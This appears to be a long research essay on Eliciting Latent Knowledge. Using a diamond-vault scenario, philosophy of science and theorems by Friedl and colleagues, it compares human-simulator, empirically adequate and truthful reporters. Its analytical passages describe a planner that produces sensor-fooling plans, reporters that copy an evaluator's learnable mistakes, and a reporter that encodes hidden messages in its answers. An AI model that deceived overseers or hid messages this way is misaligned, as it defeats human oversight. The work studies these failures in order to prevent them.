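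In the third row of the table, a reporter can meet the strongest standard without being truthful. Nobody can see atoms, and the altered stone looks and behaves as before, so whether "yes" is false about anything observable depends on what "diamond" means. In a note, van Fraassen asks whether a theory that is right about everything observable must be right about whether a cloud is electrically charged. He replies that one first has to decide whether "is electrically charged" implies that unobservable objects exist. If "is a diamond" implies that carbon atoms exist, his standard allows either answer. Similarly, in one of ELK's examples, tiny computers control people's neurons. If the computers were too small to see and left people's behaviour unchanged, a reporter could leave them out and still be right about everything observable.

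For most of what the owners care about, though, the strongest standard is as demanding as truth. It demands less about causes. In the imagined attack on the vault's memory through unknown transistor physics, the reporter could be wrong about the transistors but would have to be right about the diamond. ELK also allows a reporter to leave out how the theft happened.

Some critics think van Fraassen isn't entitled to a standard this strong. If science should avoid beliefs that experience can't test, it seems it should aim for truth only about what people have observed. Suppose nobody will ever open the vault. Then the belief that the diamond is there is no more vulnerable than the belief that every record will fit its being there, so the argument from risk appears to favour the weaker belief about the records. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen reply that belief in empirical adequacy is the weakest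 attitude that still makes sense of what scientists do. That reply concerns science, but the owners have a simpler reason to prefer the strong standard, since they want to know where the diamond is.

The strong standard doesn't include a method for meeting it. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) discusses two uses of inference to the best explanation. A horizontal inference reaches unobserved things that someone could in principle observe, while a vertical one reaches unobservable things. An inference from the door log to a stolen diamond is horizontal. Dellsén notes that van Fraassen rejects the whole rule, not just its vertical use. Norton complains that van Fraassen gives no guide to which theories deserve acceptance, and traces this to a deep scepticism about learning from experience. If Norton is right, constructive empiricism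 can define a correct answer for the owners but gives them no reason to trust any particular one.

### Where the observable ends

If the standard is truth about everything observable, it depends heavily on what counts as observable. The philosopher Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that any boundary between the observable and the unobservable would be arbitrary. He described a series that starts with looking through a vacuum, then through a windowpane, glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. No step in the series seems to mark where observation stops.

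Van Fraassen replies that "observable" is vague, like most ordinary words, but still useful because some things clearly count as observable and others clearly don't. He also cares less about the exact boundary than his critics tend to assume. He puts it at the unaided senses, but would be content if a critic counted optical microscopes as observation and stopped at electron microscopes, because his view needs only some boundary that matters for understanding science.

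People can use the word "observable" quite differently. Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, but they represent Galle's telescope as a new arrow running from Neptune to his decision, so for them Neptune became observable to him in September 1846.

Neptune was observable in van Fraassen's sense even before astronomers detected it by telescope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that large distant objects count as observable because people would see them from nearby, and Votsis gives the example of a crater on Jupiter's moon Europa. If someone had asked a reporter in 1845 whether there was a planet beyond Uranus, the strongest standard would have required "yes". But "no" might have been consistent with the records alone, since a small error in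 the law of gravity could perhaps have explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Like Neptune in 1845, the missing diamond is observable even though it is hidden from everyone who is asking.

Paul Churchland, another critic, objected that this gives distance a special status. People can move closer to a planet but can't shrink to the size of a virus. He saw this as an accident of human abilities and thought very little should depend on it. He imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye. Van Fraassen answered that if we counted these humanoids as members of our community, viruses would become observable. If we didn't, the humanoids would be reliable indicators of whatever a person with an electron microscope can detect. An AI with unusual sensors would presumably also count as an instrument until people decided to include it in their community.

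Ian Hacking's objection is closer to the vault's situation. He describes a machine that makes grids of the same shape at smaller and smaller sizes. The smallest are invisible to the naked eye, but microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles all show the same shape. Hacking thinks this would be a gigantic coincidence if the tiny grids weren't there. Van Fraassen replies that Hacking assumes the machine worked as intended, which is the point in dispute, and that agreement between instruments doesn't need to have a true explanation. Even if Hacking is right about the grids, the vault's camera and scale would also agree about a perfect copy, so their agreement can't rule out a plan that fools every sensor.

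Votsis wants to widen van Fraassen's definition of observability. Van Fraassen ties observability to the abilities of human beings as a biological kind, and Votsis argues that biological categories are a blunt way to group observers. Bloodhounds have a much keener sense of smell than most other dogs, though they belong to the same species. Bats and some rodents can hear ultrasound, while many animals between them on the tree of life can't. Votsis would group observers by the abilities they share, provided the observers can exchange information. He traces the credibility of the senses to two principles and argues that some instruments, and even purely artificial agents, can satisfy them. He calls the resulting notion "grounded observability".

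This would not change the first two rows of the table, because the strongest standard already requires "no". In the third row, however, if a suitable instrument could detect the rearranged atoms, the alteration would become observable and "yes" would no longer be acceptable.

A wider definition helps only if the instruments work. In another part of Friedl and colleagues' weather example, the AI learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". That reading fits both a calm day and a windy day with a broken gauge. If another station's readings decide the reward, a capable AI will ignore the gauge and work out the wind from the other measurements. The AI can do this because it knows about the fault. An AI that treated the gauge as an extra sense and didn't know it had jammed would be misled, just as a person watching a tampered video would be.

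### A reporter that picks a possible world

The Alignment Research Center's ELK prize results describe a reporter that meets one of the weaker standards. It uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a starting number from which a computer generates numbers that look random. With that seed, it picks a world that fits the forecast video, with the probability a human would give that world, and answers every question as if that world were real.

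The answers are all true in one world, so cross-examination would turn up no contradictions. Asking the same question twice wouldn't either, since the same internal state always leads to the same choice of world. But nothing ensures that the chosen world matches later records, let alone the diamond's unrecorded location.

The overseer with the simple Bayes net gave a probability of about 0.0001 that the diamond was gone after a reassuring video. Over a million such days, a random-seed reporter based on that overseer would answer "gone" about a hundred times. Suppose the vault had really swapped the diamond on a thousand of those days. On average, the reporter would catch 0.1 thefts out of the thousand, and nearly all of its hundred or so alarms would be false.

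Training might well produce a reporter like this if developers reward varied answers. The Alignment Research Center argues that whenever simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct translation, so is using the state as a random seed.

Many contestants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The plain random-seed reporter might do badly at this, because the second AI could find it very hard to infer that state from the chosen world. A cleverer reporter could encode a message in its choice of world. It might use facts that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could avoid questions unrelated to the vault, but wherever a human finds tampering plausible, the observations also leave open whether tampering has occurred. The reporter could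 then answer "gone" or "safe", whichever better encodes the information the second AI needs.

The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently. It gave prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals that fail only if such an assumption holds, and $1,000 honourable mentions to the best of those that fail against the plain random-seed reporter.

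## The truthful reporter: stating the hidden state of the world

The vault's owners care about the diamond itself. A person's opinion of the video and an answer that merely fits the records are both imperfect guides to the diamond's state. The main argument for a truthful reporter is that both are likely to be wrong when the owners most need them to be right.

### Why looking normal isn't enough

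Christiano and colleagues call the chain of events behind an observation its causal history. They require a reporter to distinguish the ordinary history from strange ones, such as ones involving actors or a moving picture. This requirement is mild in some ways, since the reporter may even say that a strange history "just happened by chance".

A strange sequence of events rarely looks ordinary by chance. A broken camera, for example, could show almost anything, so it is very unlikely to show people going about a normal day. Christiano and colleagues point out that a fake looks normal only because someone has worked to make it so. A planner that searches for good-looking forecasts does this work, even if nobody intended it to deceive anyone.

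Some invented numbers show how much this matters. On a quiet day, suppose 99% of possible plans keep the diamond safe, while one plan in ten billion loses it but puts a convincing picture in front of the camera. If the vault picks at random among the plans that look good, the chance that the diamond is gone is about one in ten billion. Now suppose an expert thief arrives and only one plan in a trillion would stop her. The picture trick is still available in one plan in ten billion, so

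$$P(\text{gone} \mid \text{looks safe}) = \frac{10^{-10}}{10^{-10} + 10^{-12}} \approx 0.99.$$

If the vault didn't search for a plan, it would almost certainly lose the diamond to this thief, and the video would show the loss. When it does search, it finds a plan that produces a reassuring video, but that video is wrong 99 times in 100.

Even the strictest form of empirical adequacy lets a reporter leave out tiny computers that control people's neurons, if nobody could see them or their effects. A truthful reporter can't always leave them out. In another of ELK's examples, a tiny machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts. When Alice asks him for the capital of France, the machine makes him answer "Paris". Christiano and colleagues say it would be plainly wrong to explain his answer by what he learned in school.

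They would be more lenient if Alice had asked for a random number and tiny machines had tipped Bob towards 7. People have a definite idea of how Bob knows about Paris, and the machine makes that idea false. But people have no such idea about why he picks 7, so "randomness" is an acceptable answer.

### How the direct translator works

The direct translator is ELK's picture of a reporter that could answer such questions. In the simple case where the predictor and the overseer both reason with Bayes nets, it works in three steps:

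1. The predictor runs its usual inference, which gives a joint probability distribution over its nodes.
2. For each of the overseer's nodes, the translator applies a function to some of the predictor's nodes.
3. The translator answers the question from whichever of the overseer's nodes a person would have used.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the middle step with the diamond's location. The overseer might have a single node for it, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is there. The function searches these nodes for the diamond, then checks which of the overseer's values covers that position.

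If the predictor is uncertain, the translator can add up probabilities. A pack moves around, so the function also has to read where the pack is:

$$P(\text{in pack}) = \sum_{(x,y,z)} P\big(\text{diamond at } (x,y,z) \text{ and } (x,y,z) \text{ is inside the pack}\big).$$

If this comes to 0.92, the translator answers that the diamond is no longer in the vault. The calculation doesn't use the forecast video, so a picture in front of the lens doesn't affect the answer.

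### Whether the predictor knows

The translator can only report what the predictor has worked out. In place of a formal definition of knowledge, Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest an AI knew its answer was wrong. The main ones are:

- The question is about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand.
- The AI can predict how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases.
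- Something in the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking improves its predictions.
- In the case at hand, the tracking makes its predictions much better than they would have been if the wrong answer had been right.

The case where a thief's picture later tears fits this list well. The predictor has to keep track of the picture to forecast the tear, and the pedestal that shows through the tear is bare because the diamond is gone.

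The perfect fake fits less well, because the camera shows the same thing whether the pedestal holds the diamond or the copy. A predictor could forecast the video by learning that the pedestal always ends up looking occupied, without determining which stone is on it. Christiano and colleagues don't treat their list as a set of necessary conditions. They think a predictor that forecasts a diamond because it expects a convincing fake very likely understands that the real one is gone. But a predictor that took the shortcut wouldn't be relying on that expectation, so the translator would have nothing to report.

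Extra sensors could help here even if they can't detect the copy, because they could make the predictor learn more. If it also has to forecast the door log and the footage from cameras in other rooms, tracking the real diamond after it leaves the vault would help its predictions.

### Truth and honesty

The translator inherits the predictor's mistakes, so the owners need to know when its honest answers will also be true. Friedl and colleagues give a definition of each. Let Y be the variable that a question asks about. The answer y is **truthful** if and only if Y = y. It is **honest** if and only if no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model:

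$$P_{\text{agent}}(y \mid \text{observations}) = \max_{y'} P_{\text{agent}}(y' \mid \text{observations}).$$

Here $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability that the agent's model assigns to a value of Y, and the observations are whatever the agent can access when it answers. An agent is truthful or honest only if all its answers are, including those it gives after its environment changes.

An honest best guess can still mislead people, because it leaves out how confident the agent is. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 that the diamond is in the vault, 0.35 that it is in a robber's pack and 0.25 that it is abroad. An honest reporter says "in the vault" if asked where the diamond is, but "no" if asked whether it is in the vault, since the probability that it isn't is 0.60. Both answers meet the definition, but they contradict each other. Friedl and colleagues note that someone might instead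 be asking for the agent's probabilities, which would require a different definition. Those probabilities would probably be more useful to the vault's owners.

Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which honest answers are always true. First, for any observations the agent could have, one value of Y must be the most probable in reality, and that value must almost always be the true one. Second, the agent must be capable enough to choose nearly optimal policies across changes to its environment.

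The proof builds on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that an agent's model of the environment approaches the true one as the agent approaches perfect capability in this sense. If the agent is in a position to guess correctly, the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1. Once the agent is capable enough, its own model must therefore give that answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess. The honest policies are then exactly the truthful ones.

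The theorem covers almost all environments with one decision and one reward, under two restrictions. At least one change to the environment has to change the best policy, and the agent's answer may affect its reward only directly, not by changing something else that the reward depends on. A reporter that only judges forecasts could satisfy the second restriction. A reporter would violate it if the owners moved the diamond because of its answers and its reward depended on where the diamond ended up.

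The theorem doesn't help with the theft that leaves no trace, since no agent in the vault has any basis for guessing that it happened. It might help with the perfect fake. The sensor records alone aren't enough to determine which stone is on the pedestal, but the records and the vault's plan together might be.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when an agent sometimes guesses wrong. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review finds correct. His best policy is to make the call he thinks most likely to be right, which is the honest one. Developers have no infallible review for hidden facts, so the example doesn't show that ordinary labels would have the same effect.

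If an honest reporter gives a false answer, the owners need a better predictor or more evidence, since training the reporter to translate more faithfully won't help.

### Asking whether X is true

One research programme tries to build a predictor that answers questions about truth from the start, instead of adding a reporter later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from data rather than act in it to imitate or please people. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) gave a non-technical overview. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presented the most developed version, with formal arguments for its accuracy and safety.

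The design starts with the training data. People write many things that aren't true, so if a web page contains the claim that the diamond is safe, the dataset records that somebody made this claim, with details such as the source and date. That record is usually true even when the claim is false. The dataset reserves plain statements such as "the diamond is safe" for direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

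The predictor then learns to estimate how probable each statement is, given all the data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with language models, which initially learn to predict the next words in a text. Most text contains claims rather than verified facts, so the system has to learn about truth from claims. Whenever the data contain "A wrote X", a component called the Explainer must propose "X is true" as one possible explanation. It can also propose others, such as "A wanted to mislead people". The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that together they account for what people wrote.

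Suppose such a system knows from the door log that the diamond's tag has left the building, and gives a probability of 0.01 that the diamond is still safe. A guard who has seen only the video would write "the diamond is safe" with a probability of 0.99 if it is safe and 0.95 if it isn't. The probability that the guard writes this is

$$0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 0.95.$$

The system would therefore assign a 95% probability to the guard calling the diamond safe, and a 1% probability to the diamond being safe. If the guard did write that the diamond was safe, the second probability would rise to only about 1.04%. A person could ask for either number. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that asking in the plain form gives access to what the AI "really thinks" rather than what a human would say.

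Bengio and colleagues count the system as honest if its probabilities are well calibrated and don't depend on the effects its answers will have. Like Friedl and colleagues' definition, this definition allows for error, since the data may be insufficient or the starting assumptions may be bad.

It's hard to guarantee that "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the system. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will tend to be favored as explanations because one fact can explain what many sources wrote, but a shared mistake can do that too. If a hundred guards watch a faked video, "the video looks normal" explains their reports at least as well as "the diamond is safe". The system could represent both possibilities and still attach the wrong one to the word "safe".

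Bengio and colleagues' answer relies on direct measurements and on the structure of language. Sentences get their meaning from words that the system has seen in many other sentences, so the system may be able to interpret statements that nobody has labelled. They say developers would have to validate these assumptions. In his talk, Bengio admits he can't completely rule out drift in a hidden variable's meaning, and suggests checking it against a normal language model's answers. That check might miss a drift towards human opinion, because normal language models are trained on human text.

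Bengio and colleagues say their design doesn't fully solve ELK. The Explainer works in words, so it can't reveal internal representations that have no verbal form. Bengio argues for a weaker guarantee, which holds in the limit of large amounts of data and computing power. The system might fail to mention things it has worked out, but people could trust whatever it states with high confidence. The diamond's owners could then reject any plan that the system doesn't confidently call safe. Few plans are certain to be safe, so the owners would ask about a probability instead, such as whether the chance of losing the diamond is below 1%.

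Much of this has yet to be built. The July paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice or would arrive in time to matter.

### When human words don't fit the predictor's concepts

Direct translation was easy when the predictor's nodes already represented diamonds. A predictor with an ontology mismatch might describe only atoms, or forecast the behaviour of societies without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's concepts as concepts. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, so their theorem doesn't cover any of these cases. They ask what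 it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's model of the world.

Christiano and colleagues respond by proposing a weaker requirement, which they call **narrow elicitation**. The reporter only has to avoid unambiguously wrong answers to questions that people already understand. It doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle borderline cases.

One example is an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. Somebody asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" On an ordinary day it should say "yes", because people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair. If someone had secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike, the two would look alike because a person chose a matching chair, and it would be wrong to say that nothing had happened to the chair.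 The reporter can get this right by tracking why things look alike, even if its predictor has no concept of a chair.

In a harder example, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues think the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the reporter shouldn't blame miasma. The researchers concede that the idea of miasma is too vague to support clear statements, and they wouldn't accept this case as a compelling counterexample to a training method.

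The miasma answer is useful but not strictly true, because miasma doesn't exist. The reporter gives a charitable reading of a false theory. A truthful reporter would have to reject the question or explain viruses, but narrow elicitation doesn't require either.

Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may still be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions until later. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong, so nobody needs the right answer in that case.

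This defence must handle a planner that creates borderline cases. Suppose someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant. People who want an ordinary strawberry can ask which plant it came from, then where that plant came from, and so on, until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

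People may also not realise that a question is ambiguous. For a long time they used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that in 1763 the vault had turned its owners' jade from jadeite into nephrite, and they had then asked whether their jade was still there. "Yes" would have been correct by their use of the word, even if they would have cared about the change had they known. They could at least have learned that something had happened to the stone by asking about its history.

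Developers may be able to detect that something unusual has happened without translating it into human terms. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes explaining how a model normally predicts the observations that go with a diamond staying in the vault, then looking for new predictions that this explanation doesn't cover. The researchers didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so the proposal replaces one unsolved problem with another, though the new one doesn't require a human word for whatever went wrong.

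### Too many ways to make the labels true

A further objection comes from logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which fixes what its words refer to. A translator supplies an interpretation by matching human words to parts of the predictor. Developers know from the labels which sentences should come out true, but many different matches could make those sentences true.

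Suppose the predictor has one feature, d, that is on when the diamond is in the vault, and another, v, that is on when the video will show a diamond. In the easy training scenes, d and v always agree, so every label is true whether "The diamond is there" refers to d or v. If the translator uses v, it will answer "yes" to a perfect fake. This answer is consistent with the predictor's account because the translator is using the sentence to describe the video.

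A feature could also match the labels by coincidence. Suppose a predictor has a million unrelated features, each of which is on half the time. About a thousand of them would match any given set of ten yes-or-no labels, since 1,000,000 divided by 2¹⁰ is about 977. With forty labels, the chance that even one feature matches by luck is about one in a million. But no number of easy labels would rule out v, and a translator could also combine features in complicated ways. In the extreme case, it could work out what the overseer would say and then find an interpretation of the predictor that makes that answer "true", but it would still be a human simulator.

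Putnam defended realism in 1975 by appealing to the success of science, but he soon argued against it. If a theory fits every possible observation and the world contains enough things, he argued, then the theory's words can be matched to those things in a way that makes the theory true. Unless something determines which match is right, truth requires nothing beyond fitting the observations, so a truthful reporter is no different from an empirically adequate one.

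A common reply is that causes determine the right match. People use the word "diamond" as they do because of their dealings with diamonds, not with pictures. Putnam answered that this reply is just more theory, and that a sceptic can reinterpret the word "cause" too.

His answer is less of a problem for engineers, because they can experiment on the predictor instead of adding more sentences. If they switch off d and the predictor starts to forecast that the police will find the diamond elsewhere, that is evidence that d is about the diamond. If switching off v changes only the forecast video, v is probably about the video. The general statements people make also help. For example, people say that a camera can show a diamond after a thief has taken it, which couldn't be true if "the diamond is there" meant that the video shows one.

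These checks are evidence that one interpretation is better than the others, but they don't ensure that training will find it. A human simulator would agree with the same general statements about cameras and thieves. *ELK Thought Dump* identifies semantics, the ascribing of meaning, as the central problem in ELK. The objection from logic supports this, since "make the answers true" isn't a definite instruction until developers can specify which interpretation they mean.

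### Whether there are beliefs to report

Friedl and colleagues define honesty in a way that requires an agent with a model of the world, and some philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs in any clear sense. Friedl and colleagues cite work by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein for the point that AI systems may not have beliefs that people can interpret, and for the more encouraging point that many philosophical theories would allow some AI systems to have beliefs.

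Which beliefs we attribute to an AI depends on what we take a belief to be. Representationalists focus on internal states that represent the world, while dispositionalists define beliefs by patterns of behaviour. Suppose the vault acts as though the diamond is gone, but its reporter says the diamond is still there. A dispositionalist would find evidence for both beliefs, whereas a representationalist would want to examine the predictor's internal states.

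Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that studies of models' inner workings make it increasingly hard to see the models as mere imitators. In their framework, a model shows conceptual understanding when it forms features, which are directions in the space of its internal activity. A translator could perhaps read such features, but a model can have a feature for diamonds in general without having computed where this particular diamond is.

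The objection is less of a problem for truth than for honesty, because whether an answer is true doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. To give true answers, a reporter needs only internal features that reliably track the facts, whether or not they count as beliefs. It would be a bigger problem if the features disagreed. A predictor might use one shortcut to forecast daytime videos and another for the night, with no overall view of where the diamond is. There might then be no honest answer, though there would still be a true one. The reporter would have to work it out by combining the shortcuts, which a translator that only puts the predictor's conclusions into words couldn't do.

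## Which reporter the labels themselves favour

A training method scores a reporter by how well its answers match the labels. Whether this favours a truthful reporter depends on what errors, if any, the labels contain. The labels may have no errors, or they may have random ones that nothing about the scene helps to predict, such as slips of the finger. The errors may also be learnable, as when an overseer always raises the alarm if there is glare on the lens.

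### A thousand labels

Suppose the owners have 1,000 labelled scenes, each with a "yes" or "no" to the question "Is the diamond there?" (The numbers in this example are invented.) The reporter gives a probability for each answer. Its score is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if the reporter gave the label a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave 0.5, and infinite if it gave 0.

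If every label is correct, all three reporters can reach zero loss. The human simulator can because the overseer judged every scene correctly. The empirically adequate reporter can because a true answer always fits the record, although it has to learn from the labels which of the fitting answers to give.

Now suppose 30 of the labels are wrong at random. No reporter can predict which ones, so the best any of them can do is to give the true answer a probability of 97%. The average loss per label is then

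$$-(0.97 \ln 0.97 + 0.03 \ln 0.03) \approx 0.135 \text{ nats}.$$

The human simulator does no better than the others, because the overseer's conclusion is right apart from the slips.

If the 30 errors are learnable, the simulator can predict them and reach zero loss. A truthful reporter that gives every label the same 3% chance of being wrong stays at a loss of 0.135. The empirically adequate reporter's loss depends on whether the wrong labels fit the record. A false alarm caused by glare fits it, but a "yes" after a missed glitch does not.

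| Labels | Human simulator | Empirically adequate reporter | Truthful reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 random errors | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 30 learnable errors that fit the record | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 30 learnable errors that conflict with the record | 0 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

A loss of 0.135 nats per label adds up to about 135 nats, or 194 bits, over 1,000 labels. One way to choose between models is to pick the one with the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to specify the model plus the bits needed to record the labels given its predictions. If the errors are learnable, the simulator wins under this rule unless it takes over 194 bits more to specify than the truthful reporter. That is about 24 characters of plain text, which is tiny compared with a neural network. The simulator's advantage also grows with the data, and at the same error rate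 a million labels would bring it to 194,000 bits.

The same rule shows why random errors do little harm. A reporter could memorise the 30 bad labels, but listing which of the 1,000 scenes they belong to takes about 191 bits, and stating how many there are takes about 10 more. Memorising them would use slightly more bits than it saved.

Learnable errors favour any reporter that reproduces them, not just the simulator. For example, a reporter that tells the truth except that it answers "no" whenever there is glare also has a loss of zero on the glare errors. If the exception takes 50 bits to specify, this reporter beats the plain truthful one by 144 bits, and it would still report a perfect fake on a day without glare. A full model of the overseer becomes the shortest way to reproduce the errors when they are of many kinds and would need a long list of exceptions.

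### Capable agents copy learnable errors

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for capable agents. Their model rewards an answer only for matching the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator makes a "learnable mistake" if, in some training situation, the agent's information makes one verdict most probable but a different answer most likely to be true. An agent is "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal in every training situation. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

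The glare example shows how the proof works. The agent's information shows that the diamond is there and that the overseer will say it isn't. Answering "no" earns 1 and answering "yes" earns 0, so an optimal agent answers "no". But a sufficiently capable agent has an accurate model of the world, so it believes the diamond is there, and its answer is dishonest. This last step relies on Friedl and colleagues' earlier theorem about agents in a position to guess correctly. Theorem 5.1 doesn't state that condition, though the example meets it.

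The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because an agent counts as honest only if all its answers are, so one copied mistake makes it dishonest. The reporter with the glare exception is optimal in training and counts as dishonest, but it tells the truth about everything else. The proof also shows only that an optimal agent matches the evaluator in the training situations. Showing that it does so in new situations would take a further argument.

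The theorem also applies only to agents that are exactly optimal. In the example with 1,000 labels, a truthful reporter matches 970 of them. If the developers stop training once a reporter reaches 97% accuracy, the theorem does not rule out a truthful one.

Which reporter the labels favour also depends on how the developers score answers. Suppose glare affects 100 scenes and the overseer misjudges 30 of them. The most probable label in a glare scene is still the true one, so there is no learnable mistake by Friedl and colleagues' definition. If the developers score only the reporter's best guess, telling the truth earns the highest expected reward, as it does whenever the overseer errs in fewer than half of the scenes of each kind. Log loss instead rewards a reporter for reproducing the overseer's error rate. A reporter that lowers its confidence to 70% whenever there is glare reduces its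 total loss from 194 bits to about 88, even if the predictor assigns a probability of 100% to the diamond being there.

### Correct labels that still allow a simulator

Removing every error from the labels doesn't guarantee an honest reporter. In Friedl and colleagues' code example, suppose a model learns from the engineer's correct labels for 500 programs and is then asked about 40 programs whose faults the engineer would miss. An honest model and an evaluation simulator would both score perfectly in training, but the honest model would then call all 40 programs faulty, while the simulator would call them working.

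Lemma 1 in the paper describes this kind of failure in general terms. It compares two ways of scoring an agent, U and Ũ. The training situations are ambiguous between them if the same policies are optimal for both in every one of those situations. The two scores substantially diverge if, in some situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. The lemma applies when training on U may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the training situations are ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ. Training may then produce an agent that pursues Ũ in new situations.

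The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U throughout training, so training may produce it. In the situation where the scores diverge, it does very badly under U.

Applying the lemma to reporters gives Theorem 5.2: if the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may output an evaluation simulator even though the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training. For the proof, let U reward the answer most likely to be true and Ũ the answer that matches the evaluator. U and Ũ agree when the evaluator is right but give opposite rewards on the 40 subtle faults, so the lemma applies.

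The proof assumes very little about the evaluator. A model that judges code correctly until 2030 and then always answers "working" would also be optimal in training, and the lemma allows for it as well as for the honest model.

### How much the theorems assume

"May output" is much weaker than "will output". Theorem 5.2 would hold whether training produced the simulator 99 times in 100 or once in a billion attempts. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. So a method that in fact always found the honest reporter would still count as indifferent if nobody had grounds to rule out the alternative. On this reading, the theorem is about what developers can guarantee, and it gives little information about what usually happens.

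The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem supports this only for indifferent strategies, and a strategy can give feedback on behaviour alone without being indifferent. Two reporters that give identical answers get identical feedback, but the starting parameters, the architecture, or a penalty that developers add for size or running time could still make gradient descent settle on one of them. Developers could also give feedback on a reporter's internal computation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

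Two other assumptions make honesty easier to achieve than it would be in practice. One is that the agent and its environment share the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. The other, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic, is that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and always draws the best conclusion from its evidence. Under this assumption, an overseer can be wrong because they never saw the door log, but not because they watched the video carelessly.

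Theorem 5.2 also does not establish how bad the simulator's answers would be. Its proof counts any mistake outside training as a substantial divergence, but "very badly" has no numerical threshold. An evaluator who was wrong about one new program in a million would usually cause little harm, but even an error rate that low would not protect against the vault's search for good-looking plans.

### Labels and the record

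The theorems don't mention the empirically adequate reporter, but its definition implies that a correct label can never conflict with empirical adequacy, because the true answer always fits the record. A correct label can only narrow down which of the fitting answers the reporter should give.

Labels from someone with better access can rule out a simulator of the original overseer. On the day of the unread door log, that simulator answers "yes". Someone who has read the log writes "no", which is also what the truthful and the empirically adequate reporters answer. (A simulator of the person who read the log would answer "no" as well, so the new labels rule out only the old simulator.)

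A label based on the record can separate two answers that fit the record equally well. For example, the overseer's "yes" on an ordinary day penalises the answer "no", even though "no" fits the record just as well.

A narrower claim does follow from the definitions. Suppose the labeller's verdict is a function L of the record. Let O₁ be the record of the ordinary day and O₄ the record of the day with the perfect fake. Then

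$$O_1 = O_4 \quad \Rightarrow \quad L(O_1) = L(O_4).$$

The true answers on those days are "yes" and "no", so L must be wrong on one of them. A random slip might make the two labels differ, but the difference wouldn't depend on which stone was on the pedestal. A reporter trained on labels based on the record can learn how to answer a given kind of record, but it can't be rewarded for telling apart two days whose records are the same.

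Labels from outside the record can do that. A human operator who planned the swap, or someone in the room, would write "yes" for the ordinary day and "no" for the fake. A reporter that uses only the record must get at least one of these answers wrong, while one that uses the predictor's account of the plan can get both right. The second reporter is still empirically adequate, because both of its answers fit the record. These labels therefore favour reporters that track the diamond, at least for the kinds of swap that people can stage. For other kinds of swap, a reporter could match all of these labels and still give a false answer that fits the record.

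### If developers know the overseer's blind spots

So far, training has treated each label as the right answer. Developers who know how the overseer goes wrong could instead treat each label as fallible evidence about the right answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of this idea for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The unknown there is what people value rather than where a diamond is, but the mathematics is closely related.

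In their model, a person sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s that produced them. Each sequence has a value G(s), and the person tends to choose the observations with the higher expected value,

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

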